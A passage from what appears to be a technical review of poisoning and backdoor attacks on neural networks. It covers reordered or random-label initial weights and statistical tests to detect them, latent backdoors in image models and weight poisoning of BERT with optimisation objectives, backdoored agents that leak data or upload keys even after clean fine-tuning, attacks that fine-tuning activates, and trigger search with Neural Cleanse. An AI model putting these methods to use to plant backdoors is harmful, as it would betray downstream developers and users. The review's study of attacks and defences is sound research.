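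*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar jump in dead neurons in a small dense network, just after a switch from one set of random labels to another. Dead neurons are probably not the whole explanation, because networks with leaky ReLU, which always passes some gradient, declined similarly over repeated changes. The size of the change mattered more. Replacing 10% of the labels did much more harm than replacing 1%, which did little.

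In *Learning from Setbacks*, Ravichandran, Dandi and colleagues (2023) address the contrast between Liu and Maennel and ask when starting from weights trained on random labels leads to poor generalisation. They use simplified models to examine possible causes separately, including the quality of the learned representations and complex structure in the data. The 2019 and 2020 experiments differ in too many respects to settle the question.

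### Newer architectures

All the image experiments above used convolutional or dense networks. Research on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new tasks, comes closest to a test on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes random relabelling of images as the most-studied test in this field and adds a text version, in which a single transformer block has to memorise arbitrary pairs of sequences. These tests measure whether a network can still fit its training data. Liu and colleagues' networks could fit theirs perfectly and failed only on new images, so the plasticity results do not carry over directly to their experiments.

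Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*. They re-initialised selected weights of pretrained image models before fine-tuning, and both convolutional networks and vision transformers then learned faster and reached higher test accuracy. However, these models had ordinary pretraining, and a network that has memorised random labels may have problems in more of its weights.

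### Networks that are easier to fool

Besides causing more errors on ordinary test images, the adversarial start made ResNet50 networks trained with plain SGD more vulnerable to adversarial images on all four data sets. Liu and colleagues made these images by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, a standard attack on classifiers. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) found a related effect in a two-layer network trained on 20,000 MNIST digits. Longer training on random labels led to higher test error and made the network more sensitive to changes in its input.

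Initial weights can affect robustness even when nobody has tampered with them. According to *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022), a two-layer network that starts with large random weights and changes little in training keeps a vulnerability it had at the start. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that if a pretrained model is not robust, methods that fine-tune only a small part of it produce fragile models, even when the fine-tuning includes altered images.

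Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived a limit on how far an attacker can change the output of a graph neural network, a type of network for data such as social or chemical links. For small changes of total size ε to the input features, the limit is

γ = ε · c · ∏ (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖)

The product runs over the layers, W₀ is a layer's initial weight matrix, W\* is the matrix that training converges to, t is the number of epochs, and c depends on the graph. Larger initial weights and longer training both raise the limit. However, a higher limit does not prove that a network is more fragile, and each layer doubles this one every epoch, so after 100 epochs it is far too loose to be useful for prediction. A sharper version in the paper grows more slowly when the learning rate is small. The experiments give better evidence, because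 some choices of initial weights made networks more robust without reducing their accuracy on unaltered data, with gaps of up to 50% between choices. An attacker could presumably do the reverse and supply initial weights that lower robustness while accuracy on unaltered data looks normal.

### Compared with reordering

The random-label attack requires much more knowledge than reordering. The attacker needs the network's full design, the victim's training images and enough computing power for a complete training run on many copies of those images. Maennel and colleagues' results suggest that similar images might work, but they did not measure the loss of accuracy closely enough to show how well. A tampered library draws the weights without access to the data, so it could carry out this attack only against someone who trains on a public data set. A hired trainer has the images, but also has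 simpler ways to deliver a bad network. The publisher of a pretrained model is best placed to use the attack, provided it can guess what kind of images its users have.

Grosse and colleagues rank overfitting as the milder harm. This holds for a victim who trains in the standard way, because the random-label start then barely reduces accuracy. With plain SGD, the drops in accuracy from the two kinds of attack are comparable. On CIFAR-10, which both groups used, the random-label start lowered ResNet18's accuracy by about 29 points, while the reordering attacks that left LeNet partly working lowered its accuracy by 15 to 22. The networks are too different for a strict ranking, and neither group tried both attacks on the same network.

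Training on random labels enlarges the weights, unlike reordering, which leaves their mean and variance unchanged. The distances that Liu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 imply that the adversarial weights were at least 2.3 times as large overall as the original random weights for ResNet18, and at least 5.8 times as large for VGG16. An attacker could scale them back, as Maennel and colleagues did for other reasons, but the first loss value may still be unusual. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, a fresh network starts with a loss near 2.3 (ln 10). A network that confidently predicts random labels is wrong about nine times out of ten, so its loss should start much higher, unless the victim replaces the output layer before training.

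A victim who expects a pretrained model could instead check the rank of its weight matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner layers have low rank after training on true labels, meaning a few patterns account for most of each matrix, and much higher rank after training on random labels. This check would not expose weights passed off as a fresh random draw, because random matrices also have high rank.

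The remedies also differ. Ordinary image training already includes augmentation, L2 regularisation and momentum, so most victims would undo the random-label attack without knowing about it. A victim of reordering has to suspect the initial weights and then draw new ones from a clean source.

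## 2019 to 2020: whether a victim would notice reordered weights

Grosse and colleagues call their attack easy to fix. A plot of a reordered weight matrix shows the two blocks, and visualising the filters of an attacked convolutional network shows that many of them output nothing. Shuffling the entries of each matrix then undoes the attack. But the group also argues that few victims would make these checks, because what developers usually monitor looks normal. Grosse writes in her dissertation that a user who knows about the attack can easily defeat it, while other users tend to blame bugs or the data. The claim about the remedy follows from how the attack works, but there is much less evidence for the claim about what users would do.

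### What a developer would see

Developers rarely plot whole weight matrices because, according to Grosse and colleagues, people assume that the weights are random and saving every weight of a large network takes a lot of storage. The loss also reveals little, because the network still trains normally with the neurons it has left. The loss curves with and without the attack clearly differ when compared, but the victim sees only one of them and does not know how low the loss should go. Training and test accuracy also stay close together because the few working neurons cannot memorise the training set, so the victim sees no sign of overfitting.

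A developer with a mediocre network would probably try other settings, starting with the learning rate. When Grosse and colleagues tested this on MNIST, changing the rate did not restore normal accuracy. Raising it above the default lifted the best accuracy from about 40% to 55% but made more networks fail completely. Lowering it only made training converge sooner. A dead neuron's gradient is zero, so its weights do not update at any learning rate. The small improvement from a higher rate might even mislead the developer into more tuning.

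Well-known data sets offer some indirect protection, because a developer who trained a standard network on MNIST and got 50% accuracy would know at once that something was wrong. However, the tampered library can read the shapes of the layers, so it could skip networks that look built for such a data set. The 2019 paper anticipates an arms race of this kind.

### Advice from programming forums

To find out where victims would look for the fault, Grosse and colleagues studied the advice people give when a neural network performs badly. In November 2019 and January 2020, they searched the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange for phrases such as "neural networks low accuracy". They reviewed 332 posts by hand and sorted the relevant ones into 21 questions about overfitting, 115 about poor accuracy on both training and test data, and 23 that were too vague to place. For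 each question, they recorded the kinds of advice in the replies.

The group of 115 questions best matches the symptoms of the attack. Replies suggested a bug for 32.2% of these questions, a problem with the data for 31.3%, a change to the model for 30.4%, and a change to the optimiser, loss or batch size for 27.8%. A question can count towards more than one of these figures. Only four questions (3.5%) received advice that could expose the attack. In three of those, the network was not learning at all or its loss was diverging, both of which the attacker tries to avoid.

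The remaining reply recommended a gradient check, which compares the gradients from backpropagation with estimates made by changing each weight slightly. An attacked network would pass, because the zero gradients of its dead neurons are mathematically correct. To notice the attack, the victim would have to look at the gradient values and wonder why so many were zero.

The study's numbers do not add up. The researchers say they left out 22 posts without replies, 3 duplicates and 185 unrelated questions, which leaves 122, but their three groups contain 159. Even if the 23 vague questions were part of the 115, the total would still be 136. The preprint does not explain the difference. The 3.5% figure depends only on the group of 115, so it may still be right, but it is unclear how the researchers arrived at that group.

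More seriously, the study did not observe any victims. The people asking presumably had ordinary faults in their networks, and others reasonably suggested the common causes first. A better test would give developers a tampered library and record what they do.

One of the six revealing replies found across all three groups also weakens the researchers' case. It had a score of 167 from other users, while the other five had scores of 0 or 1. It advised looking for layers whose activations are all zero or all non-zero, which could lead a victim straight to the dead neurons. Grosse and colleagues discount it because the asker's network did not learn at all, but a victim searching for help could easily find such a popular answer and try it anyway.

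A victim might also undo the attack without noticing it, and the study does not count advice that would have this effect. Replies to 14.8% of the 115 questions suggested measures such as regularisation, cross-validation or batch normalisation. Batch normalisation would probably revive the dead neurons. Grosse and colleagues claim that changing the architecture does not help, but they tested only dense networks and LeNet.

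### Why the usual statistics cannot detect a reordering

Reordering the weights in a matrix does not change their mean, variance or histogram, and a more sophisticated test of the same values does no better at detecting it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to check whether numbers come from a given distribution, measures the largest gap between F(t), the fraction of weights that are at most t, and the fraction that the distribution predicts. Reordering does not change F(t) for any t, so the result is the same before and after the attack. If the test wrongly flags 1% of clean matrices, it also flags only 1% of reordered ones. The same applies to every test that uses only the sorted list of weights, however large the matrix.

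Some backdoor detectors deliberately discard the order of the weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, so a detector should ignore such swaps. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does this by sorting all the values in each weight array, and acknowledges that this loses some information about their relative positions. A reordering attack changes what the network computes by moving individual weights between neurons, but it leaves the sorted values the same.

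*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes detectors that use histograms of the weights and of eigenvalues. Reordering the weights does not change their histogram, but eigenvalues depend on the weights' positions. Other detectors in the report take the raw weight matrices as input and ignore only the order of the neurons. On one data set, they did better than the histograms. Such a detector could in principle learn to recognise a reordering, but the programme was looking for backdoors.

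### Tests that use the position of the weights

A simple test can detect the attack if it treats each neuron separately. For neuron i with n incoming weights, let w̄ᵢ be the average of those weights and σ the standard deviation of the whole matrix, and compute

zᵢ = √n · w̄ᵢ / σ

In a clean matrix, zᵢ is close to a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a tampered row with 784 inputs, zᵢ is about −22 under an even split. If the victim raises an alarm whenever a z-value is above 5 or below −5, a layer of 392 neurons gives a false alarm for about one clean matrix in 4,500. This test would practically never miss a tampered matrix, because the z-values of the tampered rows vary by only about 0.6 around −22.

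The test still detects a weakened attack. Soft knockout with r = 0.25 packs the most negative weights into fewer rows, whose z-values are about −36. The test also works for uniformly drawn weights, as in PyTorch's default, where an even split gives z-values of about −24.

Layers with few inputs need a pooled version of the test, which adds up the squared z-values of all the rows. In the Credit networks, whose first layer has 14 inputs and 7 neurons, a tampered row has a z-value of only about −3. Under an even split, the seven squared z-values add up to about 56. In a clean layer they add up to about 7 and exceed 25 less than once in a thousand draws.

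The second matrix, B, passes the row test because each of its rows has as many large entries as small ones, but the attack is detectable from its column means. In the MNIST networks, B has 49 rows, so the mean of a clean column has a standard error of σ/7. After the attack, a typical column mean is about 5.6 standard errors from zero, positive in one half of the matrix and negative in the other. A victim should therefore test both rows and columns, which also removes the need to know which way round the library stores its matrices. In a convolutional layer, the equivalents are the mean of each filter and the mean of all weights applied to each incoming channel.

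Saving these means takes far less storage than saving the weights. The first MNIST layer, for example, has 307,328 weights but only 1,176 row and column means. The test is also harder to evade than visual inspection of a plot. An attacker could scatter the tampered rows across the matrix and rearrange the columns of B to match, so that the plot shows thin stripes instead of two blocks, but the row means would be just as extreme.

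An attacker who knew the data could evade the row test. The edges of digit images are almost always black, so the attacker could give a neuron positive weights there and negative weights in the middle. The neuron would then be off (output zero) for practically every digit, even though its average weight could be close to zero. The attacker Grosse and colleagues describe does not know the data. A victim can check for either version of the attack by running a batch of real data through the untrained network and counting the neurons that are off for every example. With an even split, about half of the first layer and practically all of the second would be off.

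Ordinary networks can also have many dead neurons, so a high count does not prove sabotage. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) reports that 75% of the neurons were dead in one dense layer of an ordinary ReLU network without batch normalisation. *Farkas layers* (2019) cites a proof that the chance of a network being "born dead", or dead before training begins, approaches one as it gets deeper. The victim should therefore redraw the same network's weights with independent software and compare the counts. If the library's networks have many more dead neurons over several draws, the library is probably at fault.

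The victim can also use independent software to remove the attack by redrawing all the initial weights before training. Shuffling the weights works equally well against a reordering attack, because randomly permuted independent draws are statistically the same as fresh ones. The shuffle has to mix the whole matrix, since swapping whole rows or shuffling within each row would leave the negative weights together and the neurons dead. Redrawing also removes attacks that change the values, such as the one on sigmoid neurons, whereas shuffling would keep the few very large weights that attack relies on. Neither remedy suits a pretrained model, because it would destroy what the model has learned. A company that hires a trainer would need proof that the initial weights came from an agreed seed.

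### Ordinary practices that might blunt the attack

Many victims might escape most of the damage because of how they build their networks. Grosse and colleagues did not test the practices discussed here, so the effect of these practices on reordered weights is inferred from the mechanism and from results on ordinary networks.

Batch normalisation before the ReLU centres each neuron's sums on zero. *Rethinking Normalization and Elimination Singularity in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that some of the normalised sums are therefore always above zero, so the neuron cannot be off for every example. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* also concludes that batch normalisation prevents neuron death, and the measurements in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* show substantially fewer dead neurons with it. Batch normalisation usually has a trainable scale and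 shift for each neuron, which could push the sums below zero again. But the scales normally all start at 1 and the shifts at 0, so reordering them does nothing.

The revived neurons would still be worse than those of a clean network at first. The weights of a tampered neuron have a negative average, so its weighted sum includes about −0.798σ times the total brightness of the image. Normalisation subtracts the average of this term but not its variation from image to image, so the neurons in the tampered block would respond mainly to dark images and the rest of the layer mainly to bright ones. Even if all pixels varied independently, two neurons in the same block would start with a correlation of about 0.64, compared with an average of zero in a clean network. In real images the correlation would be higher, since neighbouring pixels tend to brighten together. Gradients reach these neurons,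 so training can probably make them differ, perhaps after a delay.

Residual connections, also called skip connections, are less dependable. *Farkas layers* notes that they already partly prevent vanishing gradients in ordinary networks. A residual connection adds the input x of a block of layers F to the block's output, giving x + F(x). If F consists of two crossed layers with a ReLU after each, F(x) is zero but x still gets through, so the rest of the network can learn.

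In the original residual design, however, the second ReLU comes after the addition, so F(x) is strongly negative instead of zero. For dense layers of N neurons that follow the He rule, the block means give an average F(x) of roughly −0.64 · N times the average input, or about −41 times when N = 64. The sum x + F(x) is then almost certainly negative, so ReLU still outputs zero. This type of skip connection would help only if the block included normalisation, as blocks in residual networks usually do.

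With leaky ReLU, the attack could not block gradients completely. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) proves that a two-layer network with leaky ReLU learns to fit its training data from any initial weights of limited size. The proof assumes that only the first layer trains and that a flat boundary separates the two classes. Under these assumptions, the result also covers reordered weights, so an attacker could not prevent such a network from learning. Training could still be slow, because the maximum number of updates in the proof grows with 1/α², where α is the slope for negative inputs. At α = 0.01, this factor is 10,000.

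The guarantee does not hold for plain ReLU. Brutzkus and colleagues study a case in which each training example has a single non-zero input that no other example shares. The network can never learn an example if every neuron starts with a negative weight for that example's input. With random weights, this is unlikely once the layer has a few dozen neurons. But an attacker could reorder the weights so that about half of the inputs have only negative weights, and the network would never learn the examples that use those inputs, however wide the layer.

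The original attack would probably do little to transformers, because it relies on inputs that are never negative. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which shifts a layer's inputs so that they average zero for each example. A negative average weight then has no effect at the start of training, because it multiplies the sum of the inputs, which is zero. Many newer language models rescale the inputs without subtracting the mean, so the cancellation is not exact, but their inputs are still a mix of positive and negative numbers.

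## 2019 to 2026: backdoors in pretrained weights that survive fine-tuning

A victim can redraw random initial weights without losing anything, but redrawing pretrained weights would erase what the model has learned. Someone who downloads a pretrained model therefore normally changes it only by fine-tuning. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor. Their results range from complete removal to no measurable effect.

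The earliest backdoor attacks tampered with the finished network that the victim would use. An attacker who publishes a pretrained model has no access to the network the victim fine-tunes from it, so the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker does not control.

### Latent backdoors in image models

People with only a few images often build a classifier by transfer learning. They copy every layer except the last from a published "teacher" model, add a new last layer for their own classes, and train the resulting "student" on their images. They usually keep the early layers frozen, so training does not change them. At the time of the first attack on this practice, tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer.

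Yao, Li and colleagues described that attack in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) and presented it that November at a computer security conference in London as *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker publishes a teacher model and has some images of a target, such as a person whom a future face recognition system will include, but sees neither the student model's data nor its training. The backdoor is "latent" because the target is not among the teacher's classes. It has no label to produce until a victim adds one, so testing the teacher's outputs cannot reveal it.

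The attack ties the trigger to a pattern inside the network instead of a label. Write Fₖ(x) for the output of the teacher's layer k on an image x, A(x) for the same image with the trigger added, and φ for the typical output of layer k on images of the target. The attacker trains the teacher to minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(Fₖ(A(x)), φ)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the true label y, which keeps the teacher useful. The second measures how far a triggered image is from the target at layer k, and λ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the layers above k receive nearly the same input from a triggered image as from a real image of the target. If the victim freezes the first k layers, this remains true whatever the student learns. The attacker can encourage users to freeze those layers by recommending it in the model's instructions.

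Yao and colleagues tested four tasks, with a small square in the corner of the image as the trigger:

| Teacher's task | Student's task | Attack success | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German traffic signs | US traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Celebrities' faces | Faces of 65 other people | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
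| Celebrities' faces | Irises of 520 people | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

"Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" (2019) describes students trained from a backdoored teacher as comparable in accuracy to clean students. This is true of three tasks, but the face recogniser lost more than five percentage points. Its owner would notice this loss only by training a second student from a different teacher.

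The attacker used at most 50 images of the target. With a single image, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The images could also come from a different source than the student's data. Phone pictures of stop signs on a US street gave 100% success, and irises cropped from photographs found online gave 90.8%. An attacker who does not know which politician will matter later can prepare a trigger for each of several candidates. Success stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

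### Poisoned language models

Users of language models commonly fine-tune all the weights, so an attacker can rely less on frozen layers to preserve a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether a backdoor could survive such fine-tuning. In their scenario, a victim downloads a tampered copy of BERT, a language model then widely used, and fine-tunes it to classify texts. The attacker later inserts a rare string such as "cf" into a text so that the model gives it the label they want, for example to get spam past a filter.

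The attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or optimiser. In one version of the scenario, the attacker has the victim's data, which is realistic if the data set is public. In the other, the attacker has only data for a similar task from another source, such as a different collection of reviews.

The attacker wants the backdoor to work after fine-tuning but can set the weights only beforehand. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when texts with the trigger get the attacker's label, and let L_FT be the loss that the victim minimises. One step of fine-tuning changes L_P by approximately −η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to all the weights, and the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If it is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor gets weaker. Kurita and colleagues therefore minimise

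L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

Here θ stands for the weights, and the second term penalises weights at which the victim's next fine-tuning step would damage the backdoor. Before this training, the attacker also gives the trigger words the internal representation of words that normally indicate the desired label, such as "great" for a positive review.

The success rate is the share of texts from the other class that the trigger flips to the attacker's label. In film reviews, the trigger flipped 100% of negative sentences, and accuracy on normal sentences was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The attack did equally well when the attacker lacked the victim's data and used any one of three other review collections instead. Simply training the model on poisoned examples also reached 100% with two of those collections, but only 14.5% with the third.

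Results were similar for detecting offensive posts, where 97 to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks on spam filters succeeded less often. When the attacker had the victim's data, the trigger got 57.8% of spam emails past the filter and barely affected its normal performance. Without the data, the trigger worked about as often, but the filter's F1 score (a combined measure of missed spam and false alarms) fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain so many obvious signs of spam that a few trigger words cannot outweigh them.

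The trigger can also be a name that already appears in ordinary text. In one test, the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, caused the model to classify every negative review as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its own ratings without inserting anything into the reviews.

### Why clean data leaves the trigger's weights alone

A language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that gives it a row of numbers called an embedding. Suppose the row for "film" is (0.3, 0.1), the row for "cf" is (0.8, −0.5), and the victim fine-tunes on reviews that never contain "cf".

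A review with the word "film" uses that word's row, so its loss depends on the two numbers there. If their gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the row becomes (0.25, 0.12). The review does not use the row for "cf", so that row's gradient is (0, 0). No other review in the data uses it either, so after any number of epochs the row is still exactly (0.8, −0.5), unless weight decay shrinks it.

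Similar reasoning applies deeper in the network. A ReLU neuron that activates only when the trigger is present is dead on clean data, so its weights receive no gradient from that data. The trigger can still activate it, unlike the dead neurons in the reordering attack.

This explanation is incomplete, because a trigger takes effect only through later layers, which fine-tuning on clean data changes. Kurita and colleagues tested the two parts of their attack separately, using a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Replacing the embeddings alone flipped 38.6% of sentences, the gradient penalty alone flipped 50.5%, and the two together flipped 63.1%. An unchanged embedding therefore helps the backdoor survive, but it isn't enough if later layers change.

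*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input, rather than a rare word, as a trigger that makes a language model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news, the attack still worked in about 40% of cases. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so an ordinary performance test would not have raised suspicion.

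### What weakens a backdoor

Training more layers can remove a latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues placed one at the fourteenth of sixteen layers in the face recogniser, and the attack's success rate fell to 0% once fine-tuning changed any earlier layer. Training more layers also made the student models less accurate, because people who use transfer learning seldom have enough images to train a whole network. An attacker with more resources might be able to place the backdoor at an earlier layer, though Yao and colleagues could not do so reliably with theirs. Unfreezing layers is also not a general remedy, since the attack on BERT survived the training of every weight.

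Raising the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the BERT backdoor's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 65.0%, but accuracy also fell to 90.1%. The same change, combined with smaller batches, did not weaken the backdoor in the offensive-post detector when the attacker had the victim's data. In spam detection, higher rates made training unstable. Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat and might still leave an effective backdoor. Changing only the optimiser or the batch size made practically no difference.

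Weight decay shrinks weights that have no gradient, including the unused row for "cf", but it has little effect at a learning rate as low as 0.00002. When Kurita and colleagues tried a decay of 0.00001, the trigger still flipped every sentence. Even with a much stronger decay of 0.01, the usual form for this kind of model multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.00002 · 0.01 at every step, so an unused weight would still have 99.9% of its original value after 6,000 steps. L2 regularisation did help against weights trained on random labels, but there the victim trained for far longer, with a learning rate 5,000 times as high.

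The evidence on longer training is mixed, and the best of it comes from recent work on agents.

### Agents built on a backdoored model

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or operating a website. Developers often fine-tune someone else's published model on records of successfully completed tasks. Some then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A backdoor in an agent can cause an action, such as sending a customer's details to the attacker, as well as a wrong label.

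Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that such backdoors survived clean fine-tuning almost intact. They implanted a backdoor in a customer-service agent using retail tasks, then fine-tuned the model on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use with a few airline tasks. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also fine-tuned a backdoored web-navigation agent on the original training set with all the malicious examples removed, which ought to favour the defender, but the attack's success rate stayed at 100%.

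Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer service agent trained on data that was 5% malicious and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Its completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost a reward because of the backdoor. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked data and then completed the task would still have earned the full reward.

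Clean fine-tuning did far more damage to the coding-agent backdoors in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). A particular comment in a program triggers the agent to upload a file of passwords and keys. The attacker knows what kind of agent the developer is building but has none of the developer's data. The researchers tested three models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, giving each 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding tasks and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of each backdoor that they had strengthened before release.

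| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100% success. For the 7-billion-parameter model, more fine-tuning on the same data lowered success further but did not eliminate the backdoor. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one or two points during reinforcement learning could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also report a rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model when the trigger came as early as possible in the task. This could also be chance, and they say it is unclear whether such increases are reproducible. The finding that reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor's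 success rate roughly unchanged is more secure, since Boisvert and colleagues saw the same. Zhan and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others, had already found backdoors that survived reinforcement learning meant to make a model safe.

Two properties of the released model seem to affect how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning. One is strength, meaning how probable the malicious action is before fine-tuning when the trigger appears. The other is how well the backdoor's gradient agrees with the gradient of the clean data, which Kurita and colleagues used in their penalty. When Zhan and colleagues varied strength and held agreement roughly constant, success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. Better agreement also tended to help, though less regularly. The formula behind this describes a single small step, and gradients change over 3,000 steps,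 so it explains the tendency but cannot predict the outcome. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of agreement to choose the trigger.

A developer who compared the largest backdoored coding model with the original might notice something wrong. The original solved 33.7% of a set of 300 programming tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, and later training did not repair this. The same comparison would not raise suspicion about the 7-billion-parameter model, because the original solved none of the tasks and the backdoored version solved 9% after all the training.

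It is unclear why clean fine-tuning had so little effect in one study and so much in the other. The proportion of malicious examples probably does not explain the difference, since Boisvert and colleagues used 25% or 50% and Zhan and colleagues used 50%. The tasks, the amount of clean training and the initial strength of the backdoors all differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time across both set-ups. Developers therefore cannot assume that a given amount of clean training is enough.

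Fine-tuning can also change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a removal method for defenders who do not know the attacker's trigger. The defender first trains the model to link a different trigger to a different action. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, this step alone erased more than half of the original backdoors (the paper reports about 56%, but its counts of the other outcomes imply 62%). Fifteen backdoors persisted, ten became weaker, and in the other nineteen the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action instead. Recognising a trigger and carrying out the action are therefore at least partly separate in the model. When an attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, the same step erased only about 36% of them.

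### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

All of these attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fine-tuning to activate the attack. The published model behaves normally, but the unwanted behaviour appears once a user fine-tunes it on their own harmless data. The input needs no trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, and the attacker has nothing more to do after publishing the model.

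The attacker prepares the weights by simulating short fine-tuning runs on a general data set and adjusting the starting weights so that the behaviour emerges by the end of each run. A penalty during this process keeps the published model's answers close to those of a normal model. Gradients from clean data then move the weights to where the behaviour appears, whereas an ordinary backdoor survives fine-tuning because such gradients mostly leave it unchanged.

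Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four common data sets, which covered general instructions, programming, mathematics and medical questions. One attack made the model advertise a product, and another made it answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The ranges below cover the four data sets:

| Behaviour | Model | Tampered, before fine-tuning | Tampered, after | Untampered, after |
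|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1 to 48.3% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Advertising | Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6 to 65.3% | 0% |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% | 51.5 to 93.0% | 8.8 to 32.6% |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5 to 94.7% | 11.0 to 42.7% |

The advertising attack failed on the general instructions, where its success rate stayed below 1% for both models. Those data contain thousands of answers without advertisements, which probably trained the behaviour away as it emerged. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour appears only if it does not conflict with what the user is teaching the model.

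The figures for harmful requests are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning often makes an untampered model less safe too. After fine-tuning on the programming data, the untampered 3-billion-parameter model answered 42.7% of harmful requests, up from 4.4%, and the tampered one answered 89.9%, up from 3.1%. The attack roughly doubled the final rate, but a developer who saw only the tampered model might blame the fine-tuning data.

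Tampering also made the models somewhat less capable. Phi-2's score on a test of science questions fell from 76.3 to 66.5 in the advertising attack, and the larger Llama model's score on a programming test fell from 56.7 to 42.7 in the other attack. The main results come from models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method works on the much larger models that many companies now fine-tune. If it does work on them, developers will have to repeat their safety tests after fine-tuning, on the version they deploy.

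## 2019 to 2026: testing a shared model for a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place, so anyone who downloads a model has a reason to test it. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), such a user can screen the inputs and, with the model file, change the weights, but cannot influence the original training data or schedule. Tests therefore start from the finished model, usually with a few clean examples. Most look for a pattern seen in known backdoors. They carry no guarantee, and some backdoors provably escape every efficient test if a cryptographic assumption holds.

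### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests image classifiers for backdoors. A trigger is usually small, so a small change is enough to make a backdoored classifier put every image in the attacker's target class. Getting it to put every image in some other class takes a large change.

The user picks a class t and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly every image to it. The patch consists of a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and a pattern Δ of colours. It turns an image x into

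x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with m = 0 stays as it was, and a pixel with m = 1 takes the pattern's colour. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(t, F(x′)) + λ · Σm

averaged over the clean images. The first term is low when the network F assigns the altered image to class t, and the second penalises large patches. The user repeats the search for every class and then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the others.

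For that check, Neural Cleanse gives a patch of size s the score

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal curve. A class is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

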